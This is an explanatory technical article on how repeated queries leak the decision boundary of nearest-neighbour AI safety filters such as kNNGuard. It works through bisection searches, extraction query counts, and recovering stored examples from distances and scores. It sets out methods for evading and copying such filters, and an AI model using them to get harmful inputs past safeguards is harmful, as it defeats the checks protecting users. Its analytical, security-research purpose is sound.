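# Decision-boundary leakage in nearest-neighbour safety classifiers under repeated querying

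## What is a nearest-neighbour safety classifier, and where is its decision boundary?

A safety classifier is a filter between an AI model and its users that allows or blocks each input. Developers usually build one by training a separate model on a large labelled dataset. A nearest-neighbour safety classifier instead stores a small set of examples, each labelled safe or unsafe, and classifies a new input by the labels of the examples most similar to it. Much of the method's appeal is that developers can respond to a policy change with new examples instead of training a new model.

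Decision-boundary leakage is the gradual disclosure of the filter's rule through its answers. Each answer, "allowed" or "blocked", shows which side of the decision boundary one input is on. A single answer reveals very little, but someone who can query the filter repeatedly, choosing each input based on earlier answers, can work out where the boundary is and then look for a harmful input just on the allowed side. The work this takes depends on the boundary's shape, which depends on how the filter computes its decision.

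### From an input to a decision

The first component is an encoder, a model that turns a text or image into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Inputs with similar content tend to get vectors that lie close together. The filter's operator runs every stored example through the encoder in advance, and these vectors, each labelled safe or unsafe, form the reference bank. When a new input arrives, the filter measures the distance from its vector to every vector in the bank and keeps the k nearest. The input's score is the fraction of these neighbours labelled unsafe, and the filter blocks the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The decision boundary is the surface in vector space that separates blocked inputs from allowed ones.

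Distance may be measured in a straight line, but many designs use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If all vectors have length 1, both measures rank the neighbours in the same order, because cosine distance is then half the squared straight-line distance.

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) is the clearest current example of a nearest-neighbour safety classifier. It classifies prompts using a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, and its encoder is an off-the-shelf language model with unchanged weights. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) sets out the full arithmetic and keeps the original settings.

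A language model passes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector, called a hidden state. kNNGuard reads the hidden state of the last token at nine layers, evenly spaced through the model. At each layer it subtracts the bank's mean from every coordinate, divides by the bank's standard deviation, and scales the result to length 1. The bank therefore defines the coordinates as well as the labels, so replacing one stored example slightly moves every other vector.

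The filter then finds the 13 nearest bank examples at each layer by cosine distance and gives each a weight of 1/distance. The layer's score is the total weight of the unsafe neighbours divided by the total weight of all 13. A neighbour at distance 0.1 therefore counts as much as five neighbours at distance 0.5. In practice the weights may be more even, since with only 100 examples to choose from, even the nearest can be far from the input. On short inputs in a test of hallucination detection, Ronchetti measured a mean distance to the 13 neighbours of about 0.7, where 1 would mean vectors at right angles.

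kNNGuard combines the nine layer scores into one activation score by taking their weighted average. To set the weights, it computes a Fisher ratio for each layer, which is the squared distance between the average safe vector and the average unsafe vector, divided by the spread within the two groups. Layers that separate the groups better get larger weights, and the weights sum to 1.

A second branch repeats the vote in a different space. It runs the raw prompt through a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which outputs 384 numbers, and computes an embedding score from the nearest examples in that space. kNNGuard uses each score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If one branch's confidence is more than 0.1 higher than the other's, kNNGuard uses only that branch's score. Otherwise, it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. With an activation score of 0.80 and an embedding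 score of 0.45, the confidences are 0.30 and 0.05, so the final score is 0.80. If the activation score is 0.60 instead, the confidences are 0.10 and 0.05, and the final score is 0.55.

At a threshold of exactly 0.5, this rule gives the same decisions as a plain average of the two scores. When the branches disagree, the more confident one always determines the decision, either because its score is used alone or because it outweighs the other in the blend. The filter therefore blocks exactly when the two scores sum to more than 1. At any other threshold, the two-part rule gives different decisions from a plain average for some pairs of scores.

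### How well such filters perform

Mindgard, an AI-security company, developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University and reports its own benchmark results in *kNNGuard* (2026). F1 combines the share of blocked prompts that deserved blocking with the share of unsafe prompts caught, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Guardrail | Average F1 | False positive rate plus false negative rate | Time per prompt |
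|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard, both branches | 87.4% | 26.3% | about 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 454.6 ms |

Mindgard cautions that the rows are not fully comparable, because each rival was tested only on the domains relevant to it. kNNGuard's F1 also varies widely across its six domains. In the three about staying on topic, it was 99.1% for code instructions, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts. If the reported average weights all six equally, the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) average about 77%, and these cover the inputs an attacker is most likely to send. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety rules, and a prompt injection inserts instructions that override the application's own.

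Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on two small open models and measured AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is equal to guessing). On short prompts from a content-safety dataset, the fused score's AUROC was 0.810 with one model and 0.746 with the other, and it was lower still on long inputs. The score ranks inputs decently but makes many errors, so a person probing such a filter will find some unsafe prompts that it already allows, without having to work out where the decision boundary is.

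Two other systems vary the design. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) applies the method to text and images together. Its bank is far larger, with about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, and its vote is unweighted. Each layer's score is the fraction of neighbours that are malicious, and the filter averages these scores over a range of layers. In the text version built on Phi-3.5, five neighbours at each of 16 layers give 80 votes, and the threshold of 0.65 requires about 52 of them to be malicious. The system reached an F1 of 0.87 over text and images but missed 39% of the text jailbreaks in the test set.

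*RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines a nearest-neighbour vote with the prediction of a separate language-model classifier. It builds its bank by embedding examples from one benign and 20 harmful categories with a text encoder, then adds artificial examples, generated through many small noisy steps that keep each new vector close to known harmful ones. A language model paraphrases and summarises the incoming prompt, and the filter averages the neighbour vote over all these versions. It then combines this average with the classifier's prediction and applies a threshold, so the decision boundary depends on the classifier as well as on the geometry of the bank. Yuan and colleagues report that the system still detected 100% of harmful requests after attackers' strings had been added to them.

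### The boundary with a single neighbour

The geometry is easiest to see with k = 1, where an input takes the label of the closest example. Each example has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other example. The border between two neighbouring cells lies on the perpendicular bisector of their examples, which is the line (or flat surface, in higher dimensions) that crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at right angles.

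Most of these borders do not affect the filter's answer. An input that crosses between two unsafe cells is still blocked, so the decision boundary consists only of the borders between safe and unsafe cells. *Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2022) defines a class boundary this way, as a union of adjoining borders, each fixed by two points of different classes. However irregular the boundary looks, it is made of flat pieces, each determined by one safe and one unsafe example.

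Suppose the bank holds four points in the plane: a safe example at (0,0) and unsafe examples at (4,0), (0,4) and (6,6).

- The bisector between (0,0) and (4,0) is the line x = 2.
- The bisector between (0,0) and (0,4) is the line y = 2.
- The bisector between (0,0) and (6,6) is the line x + y = 6.

The classifier allows an input only if it lies on the safe side of all three lines. Any point with x below 2 and y below 2 has x + y below 4, so the third condition excludes no further points. The allowed region is therefore the quarter-plane x < 2 and y < 2. Its boundary consists of two half-lines that meet at (2,2), and the example at (6,6) does not affect it.

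Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls an example relevant if removing it would change the classification of some point, and proves that discarding all the irrelevant examples changes no classification. In the four-point bank, (6,6) is irrelevant, so no number of allowed-or-blocked answers can distinguish that bank from the same bank without (6,6).

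Eppstein informally estimates that, for n points in d dimensions with a smooth enough boundary, the number of examples that are relevant in this sense is on the order of n^((d−1)/d). For 100 points, that gives about 10 in the plane and about 99 in the 384 dimensions of kNNGuard's sentence encoder. The estimate concerns large datasets in few dimensions, so the second figure is not reliable, but it suggests that nearly every example in a small bank of long vectors may shape the boundary.

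### What voting and weighting change

When the classifier takes an unweighted vote among several neighbours, the boundary still consists of flat pieces. The number of unsafe neighbours can change only where two examples tie for the last place among the neighbours counted. If one is safe and the other unsafe, swapping them can change the decision, and where it does, the boundary runs along their bisector. Neither has to be the closest example, so the position of a piece of the boundary may depend on examples some distance away.

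The mix of labels in the bank also starts to matter. In the four-point bank, a majority vote among three neighbours blocks every point in the plane, because only one example is safe and at least two of the three neighbours are therefore always unsafe. kNNGuard uses 13 neighbours and a bank with 50 examples of each kind, so either label can win the vote.

Weighting votes by distance bends the boundary. With three neighbours, straight-line distances, weights of 1/distance and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier for the four-point bank allows a query when the safe example's weight exceeds the combined weight of the two nearest unsafe examples. The boundary moves from x = 2 to about 1.56 on the x-axis, and from the corner at (2,2) to about (1.10, 1.10) along the diagonal. Under the one-neighbour rule, the allowed region is a quarter-plane that extends left and downwards without end. The weighted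 vote shrinks it to a closed, rounded patch around the safe example, which ends on the left at about x = −2.87 on the axis. The patch is closed because the distances become nearly equal far from all the examples, so two unsafe votes outweigh one safe vote.

The threshold also changes the boundary's shape. Suppose the bank holds only the safe point (0,0) and the unsafe point (4,0), each with a vote weighted by 1/distance. A threshold of 0.5 puts the boundary at the line x = 2. At 0.75, the filter blocks only points at least three times as far from the safe example as from the unsafe one, and the blocked region shrinks to a disc of radius 1.5 centred on (4.5, 0).

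The boundary of kNNGuard combines these effects. While the list of 13 neighbours stays the same, the score varies smoothly and the boundary curves. Where a safe example replaces an unsafe one as the 13th neighbour, or the reverse, the score jumps, and the boundary can follow a flat piece of their bisector. The classifier uses ten vector spaces, one for each of nine layers and one for the sentence embedding. In Ronchetti's tests, each hidden state had 2,560 coordinates, and the ten spaces together had 23,424. Yet the decision depends on the input only through its distances to 100 examples in each space, or 1,000 numbers in all. This follows from the published formulas without any experiment, but how far an attacker can exploit it is a separate question.

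### The attacker

An analysis of leakage must specify what the attacker knows, what they may submit and what they see. The baseline attacker here knows that the filter compares inputs with stored examples, but does not know the examples, their labels or the threshold.

An attacker who also knows the encoder has a large advantage, because they can compute the vector of any text on their own computer. It is plausible that an attacker would know it. kNNGuard uses off-the-shelf encoders, and Azov and colleagues note that SALLIE works directly only with open-weight models that the operator runs itself, since it has to read their hidden states. Anyone can download the same weights, though the attacker still has to find out which model the operator chose.

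The attacker submits ordinary inputs one at a time and may choose each after seeing the previous answers. In some geometric arguments, the attacker can also submit any vector, such as any point in the plane of the four-point example, but a person typing text into a chat window cannot.

Under label-only access, the attacker sees only "allowed" or "blocked", and can misread even that. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, describes a system that replaces a blocked response with a stock apology. The model behind the filter may also refuse an input that the filter allowed. If the two refusals read alike, the attacker will sometimes record an allowed input as blocked.

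Evasion means finding one input that the filter wrongly allows, which is a different goal from mapping the decision boundary. In the four-point example, an attacker whose input sits at (3,1) can evade the filter by moving it a little over one unit to the left, without knowing about the line y = 2. The moved input is useless, though, if the change has removed the harmful request. Wang and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model's response is harmful.

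Extraction means building a copy of the filter's decisions, which in the example requires both lines. The usual measure of a copy is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original, but this can be misleading. If inputs are spread evenly over the square from (0,0) to (6,6), the filter allows 4 of the 36 units of area. A copy that blocks everything therefore has a fidelity of 89%, though it contains no information about the boundary. A copy that includes the line x = 2 but not y = 2 has a fidelity of only 78%, yet it would be more useful to an attacker trying to get the input at (3,1) through.

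## How can yes-or-no answers reveal the boundary, and how many are needed?

Suppose for now that the attacker can submit any vector and sees only "allowed" or "blocked". Suppose also that the filter uses a single nearest neighbour and straight-line distance, and always gives the same answer to the same input. Someone typing text has much less freedom than this attacker, and some filters return more than a label. Later sections cover both complications.

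### Locating one boundary point

The attacker starts with one allowed vector and one blocked vector, which are easy to find because a greeting and a blatantly dangerous request will usually do. The straight segment between them must cross the decision boundary, and the attacker locates a crossing by bisection, starting with a query at the segment's midpoint. There must be a crossing between the midpoint and whichever end got the opposite result, so the attacker keeps that half of the segment and repeats the step.

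After q queries, a segment of length L has shrunk to L/2^q. The attacker therefore needs about log2(L/ε) queries to locate a boundary point to precision ε. Ten queries shrink the segment by a factor of 1,024 and twenty by a factor of about a million, so extra precision takes few additional queries.

Bisection needs only two points with different labels, so it works equally well on a boundary of any shape, including the curved boundary of a distance-weighted vote. However, it finds only one crossing. If the segment between the points passes through allowed, blocked, allowed and blocked regions in that order, bisection finds one of the three crossings and does not detect the other two.

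### Reconstructing the four-point boundary

The four-point bank has a safe example at (0,0) and unsafe examples at (4,0), (0,4) and (6,6). The filter allows exactly the inputs with x < 2 and y < 2. An attacker who knows neither the examples nor this rule can still work out the boundary from the filter's yes-or-no answers.

The first search runs along the x-axis from (0,0), which is allowed, to (5,0), which is blocked. The midpoints are at x = 2.5 (blocked), 1.25 (allowed), 1.875 (allowed), 2.1875 (blocked) and so on. After ten queries, the attacker knows that the boundary crosses the axis between x = 1.997 and x = 2.002. A second search, from (0,1) to (5,1), takes ten more queries and gives the same range at y = 1. Two points determine a line, so the attacker has the edge x = 2. Two vertical searches, from (0,0) to (0,5) and from (1,0) to (1,5), reveal the edge y = 2 in the same way.

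That makes 40 queries, plus seven to check the endpoints' labels. The result is slightly less accurate than the individual readings because the attacker has to extend each line beyond the measured points. At the corner (2,2), an edge's position can be off by three times the error in a single reading. Spacing the searches further apart would reduce this error.

The attacker also has to notice that there is a second edge. If x = 2 were the whole boundary, the filter would allow (1.9, 5). It blocks that point, so a single query shows that another edge exists. Queries like this can disprove a proposed boundary, but no finite number of them can confirm one everywhere.

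None of these queries can reveal the example at (6,6), which is irrelevant only because of the other examples in the bank. Suppose the operator adds a fifth example, a safe one at (20,20). The 47 queries still get the same answers, so the attacker's drawing still looks correct, but it now lacks the allowed region around (20,20). The example at (6,6) now also affects the boundary. The filter blocks (12,12) because (6,6) is the closest example, and would allow it if the operator deleted (6,6).

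### Which stored examples leave a trace

Only the relevant examples, those whose removal would change some answer, leave a trace. Eppstein gives a procedure for finding them all when the whole bank is known:

1. Connect all the examples into a single network with the smallest possible total length. Wherever a link joins a safe example to an unsafe one, mark both as relevant.
2. Take each marked example in turn, and compare it only with the examples of the opposite label. Mark those whose cells would border its own.
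3. Repeat the second step for every newly marked example until no more appear.

In the four-point bank, the links from (0,0) to (4,0) and to (0,4) mark three examples as relevant. The example at (6,6) links only to another unsafe example, and the later steps never reach it. With long vectors, the procedure solves a number of small optimisation problems proportional to the bank's size times the number of relevant examples. For a bank of 100, this is at most on the order of 10,000 problems, so an operator could run this check.

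The first step matters most for leakage because a boundary can consist of several disconnected components, and Eppstein proves that the network crosses each of them at least once. The later steps spread from one flat piece to its neighbours until they cover the component. An attacker can imitate this spreading by using further bisections to follow the boundary from a known point. But the attacker cannot build the network without the stored examples, and the answers so far do not indicate whether there are components that no search has crossed.

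### One flat piece in many dimensions

A flat surface in D dimensions has the equation w1x1 + … + wDxD = b. It has D + 1 coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves the surface unchanged, so D numbers determine it. The attacker can get them from D boundary points, provided the points do not all lie in a flat set of lower dimension than the surface. This means two points in the plane and 384 in the 384 dimensions of kNNGuard's sentence encoder. At ten queries per point, finding one flat piece of the boundary takes 3,840 queries.

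All 384 points must lie on the same piece of the boundary, so the attacker has to keep the searches close together. This doesn't necessarily require more queries, because shorter searches reach finer precision in the same number of steps. If the searches are spaced as far apart as each one is long, in mutually perpendicular directions, rounding errors can tilt the reconstructed piece by about one degree at most.

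In experiments, attacks on classifiers with a single flat boundary needed a similar number of queries per dimension. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, attacked such a classifier with 64 input dimensions, using only its labels. Their algorithm keeps an approximation of the set of boundaries consistent with the answers so far, and constructs each new query to shrink that set quickly. It needed 900 queries, or about 14 per dimension, to reduce the error in the boundary's direction to 0.0001. Plain bisection needs about the same number per dimension, since halving an interval until it is 10,000 times shorter takes a little over 13 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the attack cost nine cents.

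### Why finding every piece is harder

Each flat piece of the boundary comes from one safe and one unsafe example, so a bank with 50 of each has at most 2,500 pieces. In 384 dimensions it has all 2,500, provided that no stored vector is an exact weighted average or extrapolation of others. With fewer examples than dimensions, that condition guarantees that any chosen pair has a point equally close to both and further from the other 98 examples. Every safe cell therefore borders every unsafe cell, and all 100 examples are relevant. An example can be irrelevant, as (6,6) is, only if the bank is large compared with the number of dimensions or has some special arrangement.

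An attacker can reconstruct all 2,500 pieces with about 2.8 million queries, rather than the 9.6 million needed at 3,840 queries each. The orientation of each piece depends only on the difference between its two examples, and the differences among 100 examples span just 99 directions. Once the attacker has reconstructed 99 suitably varied pieces, which takes about 380,000 queries, they know these directions and can ignore all others. Each remaining piece then takes 99 boundary points instead of 384.

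The number of queries needed also has a lower limit, because each answer carries at most one bit. The 100 examples have 38,400 coordinates between them, and the boundary depends on nearly all of that information, so no strategy can in general recover the boundary to ten binary digits per coordinate with fewer than about 380,000 queries. These totals are calculated for an idealised filter, not measured in an attack.

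They also leave out the queries needed to find the pieces. A bisection ends at a boundary point without identifying the two examples responsible for it, so many searches land on pieces the attacker already knows. Even if each random search were equally likely to hit any of the 2,500 pieces, it would take about 21,000 searches, or 210,000 queries, to hit every piece at least once. Real pieces differ in size, and the smallest could take far longer to find.

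*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) shows this difficulty in a simple case, where exactly one of n locations has a different label from the rest and the learner has to find it. Each query normally eliminates one location, so in the worst case the number of queries grows in proportion to n. Bisection doesn't help because the learner has no point with the odd label to start from.

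The same paper describes a way to avoid testing every location when the boundary is a single straight line. If the n locations lie on a circle and the line separates one of them from the rest, a learner limited to those locations still has to test them one by one. A learner that can query any point can go far outside the circle, where the side of the line containing the separated location covers almost half of all directions, and quickly narrow down the direction by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities.

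That shortcut may not work for a nearest-neighbour filter. In two dimensions, a safe example surrounded by unsafe ones has a small closed cell that distant queries cannot detect. Random queries within a square of side 100 would hit a cell of area 1 once in 10,000 attempts on average. With 100 examples in 384 dimensions and a single neighbour, closed cells cannot normally occur, but distance-weighted voting can still enclose an allowed region, as it does in the four-point example. Querying from far away is also impossible if the filter scales every vector to length 1.

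### Extraction as active learning

An attacker rarely needs every piece of the boundary, and learning theory offers a way to count the queries needed for an approximate copy. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled instead of receiving a ready-made labelled set. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an attacker extracting a classifier does the same thing, with the classifier supplying the labels. The attack most closely matches query synthesis, the version of active learning in which the learner can make up any input.

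Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction through an experiment. The attacker knows the class of classifiers, such as all those with one flat boundary, but not which member the operator uses. The attacker sends up to q inputs, sees their labels and produces a copy. The copy succeeds if its error, on a measure fixed in advance, is at most ε. An attack is an ε-extraction of complexity q and confidence γ if it succeeds with probability at least γ against every classifier in the class.

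The last condition excludes lucky guesses. The copy of the four-point filter that blocks everything has a fidelity of 89%, so it would pass at ε = 0.12 without any queries. But always blocking is not an ε-extraction attack, because it would fail against other banks.

With this definition, any query-synthesis algorithm is also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries. Choosing the queries can greatly reduce the number needed. To find a single cut-off point on a line with error ε, a learner given random labelled points needs on the order of 1/ε of them, while bisection needs about log2(1/ε) queries. At ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 random points compared with 10 chosen queries. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, the best active methods need on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries.

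Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked classifiers with curved boundaries, including kernel support vector machines, which score an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to stored examples. Their method trains a rough copy, generates random inputs, queries the one the copy is least sure about, and retrains. It was 5 to 224 times as efficient as an earlier attack. Kernel support vector machines resemble a distance-weighted vote, so a similar approach might work on a nearest-neighbour filter, but the experiments did not include one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys later extraction research and discusses query guarantees for tree-based and linear classifiers, but describes no extraction attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers.

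General bounds on the number of labels a learner needs often include the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. For flat boundaries in 384 dimensions, it is 385. Nearest-neighbour classifiers with 100 freely placed examples have a VC dimension at least that high, because two examples are enough to produce any flat boundary.

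The disagreement coefficient, θ, is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r. Here D(r) is the share of inputs on which at least one classifier is wrong, counting only classifiers that differ from the correct one on at most a share r of inputs. For a cut-off point on a line, θ is about 2, because nearby cut-offs disagree only in a narrow band around the true one. If a small allowed pocket could be anywhere, each candidate classifier is wrong on very few inputs, but the candidates' errors together cover the whole space. θ is then very large, and active learning loses most of its advantage.

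Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite bounds on the number of labels an attacker needs when a filter may alter its answers as a defence. Let d be the VC dimension, θ the disagreement coefficient, and ν the original classifier's error rate on the labels the attacker receives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a passive learner needs about d(ν + ε)/ε² labels to come within ε of that error rate, and an active learner needs about dθν²/ε². If the filter doesn't alter its answers, ν is zero, so the passive figure falls to d/ε. The main term of the active figure disappears, leaving only terms that grow much more slowly as ε shrinks.

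Neither quantity reliably gives the number of queries needed by an attacker who can invent inputs. The class with one odd label among n locations has a VC dimension of 1, yet can require n − 1 queries. In the circle example, the difficulty depends on whether the learner may query points outside the original set. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* proposes the synthesized halving dimension as a candidate measure for invented queries.

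### A lower bound for nearest-neighbour classifiers

The results so far mostly concern what an attacker can achieve, but *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a limit on any attack against a one-nearest-neighbour classifier in one specific setting.

The data lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class. Each segment has length m, and the two are a distance z apart. The classifier stores about 2m examples drawn at random from the segments, or roughly one per unit of length. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the segments, the true labels and the learning method, but not which examples the classifier stored.

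After the queries, the attacker must commit to a plan that shifts each possible input by at most z/10. The plan's score is the share of inputs that end up misclassified. With probability at least 0.9, this score must be at least 1 − λ times the best score possible for someone who knows the stored examples. Głuch and Urbanke prove that, for some positive λ that depends on z, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to m.

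This is because the classifier's weak spots are scattered at random. Suppose the upper segment has a long gap between stored examples. An input in the middle of the gap, shifted down by z/10, is 0.9z from the lower segment. The classifier gives it the wrong label if the nearest upper example is more than 0.9z away and a lower example lies almost directly beneath it. This requires a gap of at least about 1.8z. The attacker learns almost nothing about gaps elsewhere from a query near one gap, and so has to search the segments bit by bit.

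The proof uses a counting argument. An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different plans. If each plan works against only a tiny share of the possible banks, the attacker needs many plans, and therefore many queries. For example, if no plan works against more than one bank in a million, succeeding 90% of the time takes at least 20 queries. In the two-segment setting, the share of banks that any one plan works against shrinks exponentially as m grows, so the required number of queries grows in proportion to m.

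The result depends on the type of classifier as well as on the data. Głuch and Urbanke note that if the classifier separated the same two segments with a single straight line, two bisections would approximately recover that line, regardless of the number of training examples. They suggest that the number of queries needed is closely connected to a classifier's degrees of freedom, but say that VC dimension does not capture this connection.

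### What the bound means for a bank of 100

A bank of 100 examples corresponds to m = 50, but the theorem does not give a specific number of queries for it. "In proportion to m" means at least c × m for some constant c, and the proof does not specify how c depends on z. The minimum would be 50 queries if c were 1, but less than one query if c were 0.01, which would make the bound useless at this size.

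Even a minimum of one query per stored example would give little protection, since an attacker sending one query a second could send 100 in under two minutes. Full reconstruction takes many more queries, mainly because of the number of dimensions. The theorem does not cover that effect because it applies only to the plane, and Głuch and Urbanke only conjecture that a similar result holds in higher dimensions. A bound proportional to the number of stored examples would matter more for a system such as SALLIE, which stores about 65,000. However, the proof is for a single neighbour in a single space, while SALLIE takes a vote among several neighbours over many layers.

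The theorem also defines success far more strictly than most attackers need. The plan has to come close to the best possible result over all inputs, and the attacker cannot query the classifier again after committing to it. Someone trying to get a single harmful request past a filter can keep querying and needs to succeed only once.

In the four-point example, an attacker with a blocked input at (3, 1) can search for the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment between that input and the allowed point (0, 0). Ten queries locate the boundary near (2, 0.67), about 1.05 units from the blocked input, compared with 1 unit for the shortest move to the boundary. The last allowed midpoint is already an evasion in vector space, and finding it takes a quarter of the queries needed to draw the two edges.

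## How much more do scores, distances and abstentions reveal?

A filter's operator may return a risk score with each decision so that developers can tune their applications, show the stored example behind a block, or refer doubtful inputs to a human reviewer. With some of these additions, a few answers can reveal as much as thousands of yes-or-no labels. Suppose again that the attacker can submit any vector.

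One response discloses at least as much as another if an attacker can work out the second from the first. By that test, four possible responses of a single-neighbour filter fall into a clear order. The nearest example's location gives its distance from the query. Distance and identity (a name such as "example B") include the identity. The identity gives the decision, once the attacker knows whether that example is safe or unsafe. None of these steps works in reverse. For a query at (3,1) in the four-point bank, the responses are:

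| Response | What the attacker sees | Queries needed to copy n examples in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the nearest example | (4,0) | Fewer than 4n, exact copy |
| Distance and identity | Example B, 1.41 away | At most 6n − 6, exact copy |
| Identity alone | Example B | On the order of n log(1/ε), approximate copy only |
| Safe/unsafe label | Blocked | Cannot recover irrelevant examples |

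### Copying a bank in the plane

Dickerson, Eppstein and Goodrich proved the bounds for locations, distances and identities in *Cloning Voronoi Diagrams via Retroactive Data Structures* (2010). They had commercial databases in mind, such as a coffee chain's website that returns the nearest branch, but a single-neighbour filter has the same geometry.

An attacker who learns the location of the nearest example from each query can draw the Voronoi cells of the examples found so far, within a square that contains the whole bank. If any example is missing, at least one corner of a drawn cell is closer to it than to any known example, so a query at that corner finds a new example. Once queries at every corner return only known examples, the drawing is complete.

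In the four-point bank, querying the corners of the square from (−1,−1) to (7,7) returns all four examples. The cells have six other corners to check: (2,2), (3.5,3.5) and the four points where a border between cells meets the edge of the square. These ten queries recover the bank exactly, including the example at (6,6), which no number of allowed-or-blocked answers can reveal.

An attacker who sees distances needs extra queries to work out each example's location, but the copy is still exact. A distance also rules out hidden examples nearby. If the nearest example is 3 units away, the disc of radius 3 around the query contains no examples.

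Identities give no such guarantee, because any finite set of queries leaves some small disc unqueried. Suppose six examples sit evenly around its edge and a seventh sits at its centre. Every point outside the disc is closer to one of the six, so no query returns the seventh. Dickerson and colleagues show that such a disc can hide any number of examples, so the attacker can never be certain how many the bank holds.

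The attacker can still make an approximate copy by using bisection to find the borders between cells. In a square of side 1, this distinguishes any two examples at least ε apart and takes a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε) for each example found. Dividing the square into ever smaller boxes instead takes a number proportional to 1/ε.

A safe/unsafe label discloses less than an identity. Queries at (3,1) and (5,5) both return "blocked", although their nearest examples differ.

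The proofs count the corners of cells in the plane, and those counts do not carry over to 384 dimensions, but the ranking of responses does. The ranking matters because showing the neighbours is the traditional way to explain a nearest-neighbour decision, as *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) notes. Showing users the stored text behind a block is the most revealing response in the table, because anyone with the same encoder can compute the text's vector.

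### Locating an example from its distances

The squared distance from a query q to a stored example e is |e|² − 2q·e + |q|². The term |e|² is the same for every query, so subtracting one query's equation from another's cancels it and leaves a linear equation in the coordinates of e. In D dimensions, D + 1 distances give D linear equations, which determine e unless all the queries lie in a single hyperplane.

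Take the example at (4,0), and call its unknown coordinates (a, b). It is the nearest example to each of three queries:

- From (3,0), the squared distance is 1, so (a − 3)² + b² = 1.
- From (3,1), it is 2, so (a − 3)² + (b − 1)² = 2.
- From (4,1), it is 1, so (a − 4)² + (b − 1)² = 1.

Subtracting the equation for (3,0) from the one for (3,1) gives 1 − 2b = 1, so b = 0. Subtracting the equation for (4,1) from the one for (3,1) gives 2a − 7 = 1, so a = 4.

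In the 384 dimensions of kNNGuard's sentence encoder, an attacker could locate an example from its straight-line distances to 385 queries. Cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is linear in the example's vector e, so 384 queries would be enough. If the filter returned only the distance to the nearest example, the attacker would need a separate set of queries for each of the 100 examples, or about 38,400 in all. If it returned the distances to all 100, the same 384 queries would locate all of them. By comparison, reconstructing the boundary of an idealised filter from labels took about 2.8 million queries.

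For comparison, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, attacked face recognition systems that store one vector of 512 numbers per user and accept a face if its vector is close enough. When the system returned similarity scores, about 50 queries recovered the stored vector almost perfectly. They needed fewer than 512 because they chose queries along the directions in which real face vectors vary most. With random query vectors, solving for the stored vector from the scores had still not recovered it after 500 queries.

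Yes-or-no answers took far more queries. The attacker first needs one accepted vector, which takes 1/FMR attempts on average, where FMR is the share of strangers the system wrongly accepts. Bisection then finds D + 1 points on the edge of the accepted region. With straight-line distance, this region is a ball centred on the stored vector, so all the points are equally far from the centre and the same linear equations give the stored vector's position. With 20 halvings per point and an FMR of 1%, the total is about 10,360 queries. Rahimi and colleagues recovered 97.6% to 100% of the vectors across their tests, with an error below 1% of the acceptance threshold. Adding a generative model of faces cut the total to about 2,000 queries.

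The yes-or-no attack does not transfer directly to a nearest-neighbour safety classifier, because the classifier's boundary depends on pairs of examples instead of forming a ball around a single example. But such balls would appear if an operator also rejected every input more than a fixed distance from all stored examples.

Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploit the Leak*, found even larger differences for templates made of symbols, where distance is the number of positions that differ. For a template of n symbols with q possible values each, an attacker who sees the distance needs on the order of nq queries. This falls to q queries if the system also shows which positions are wrong, and to one if it shows the correct values. For binary templates with yes-or-no answers, the number of queries grows exponentially with n, mainly because the attacker has to find a first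 accepted input by trial and error. An attacker facing a safety filter avoids most of that search, since allowed and blocked inputs are both easy to find. Durbet and colleagues also point out that malware or side channels, such as response times, can expose distances that a system was not designed to return.

### What a score discloses

With votes weighted by 1/distance, a stored example's weight grows without limit as a query approaches it, while the other neighbours' weights barely change. The score therefore approaches the example's own label, 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The formula divides by zero when the query matches the example exactly, so an implementation needs a special rule for that case.

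In the four-point bank with three neighbours, an approach along the x-axis to the unsafe example at (4,0) gives these scores:

| Query | Distance to (4,0) | Score | 1 − score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 1 | 0.783 | 0.217 |
| (3.9,0) | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| (3.99,0) | 0.01 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

The last column is nearly proportional to the distance when the query is close to the example. An attacker can therefore work out the distance from a score near 1, but has to estimate the constant of proportionality, which depends on the other neighbours. The attacker can home in on a stored unsafe example by moving the query in whichever direction brings the score closer to 1.

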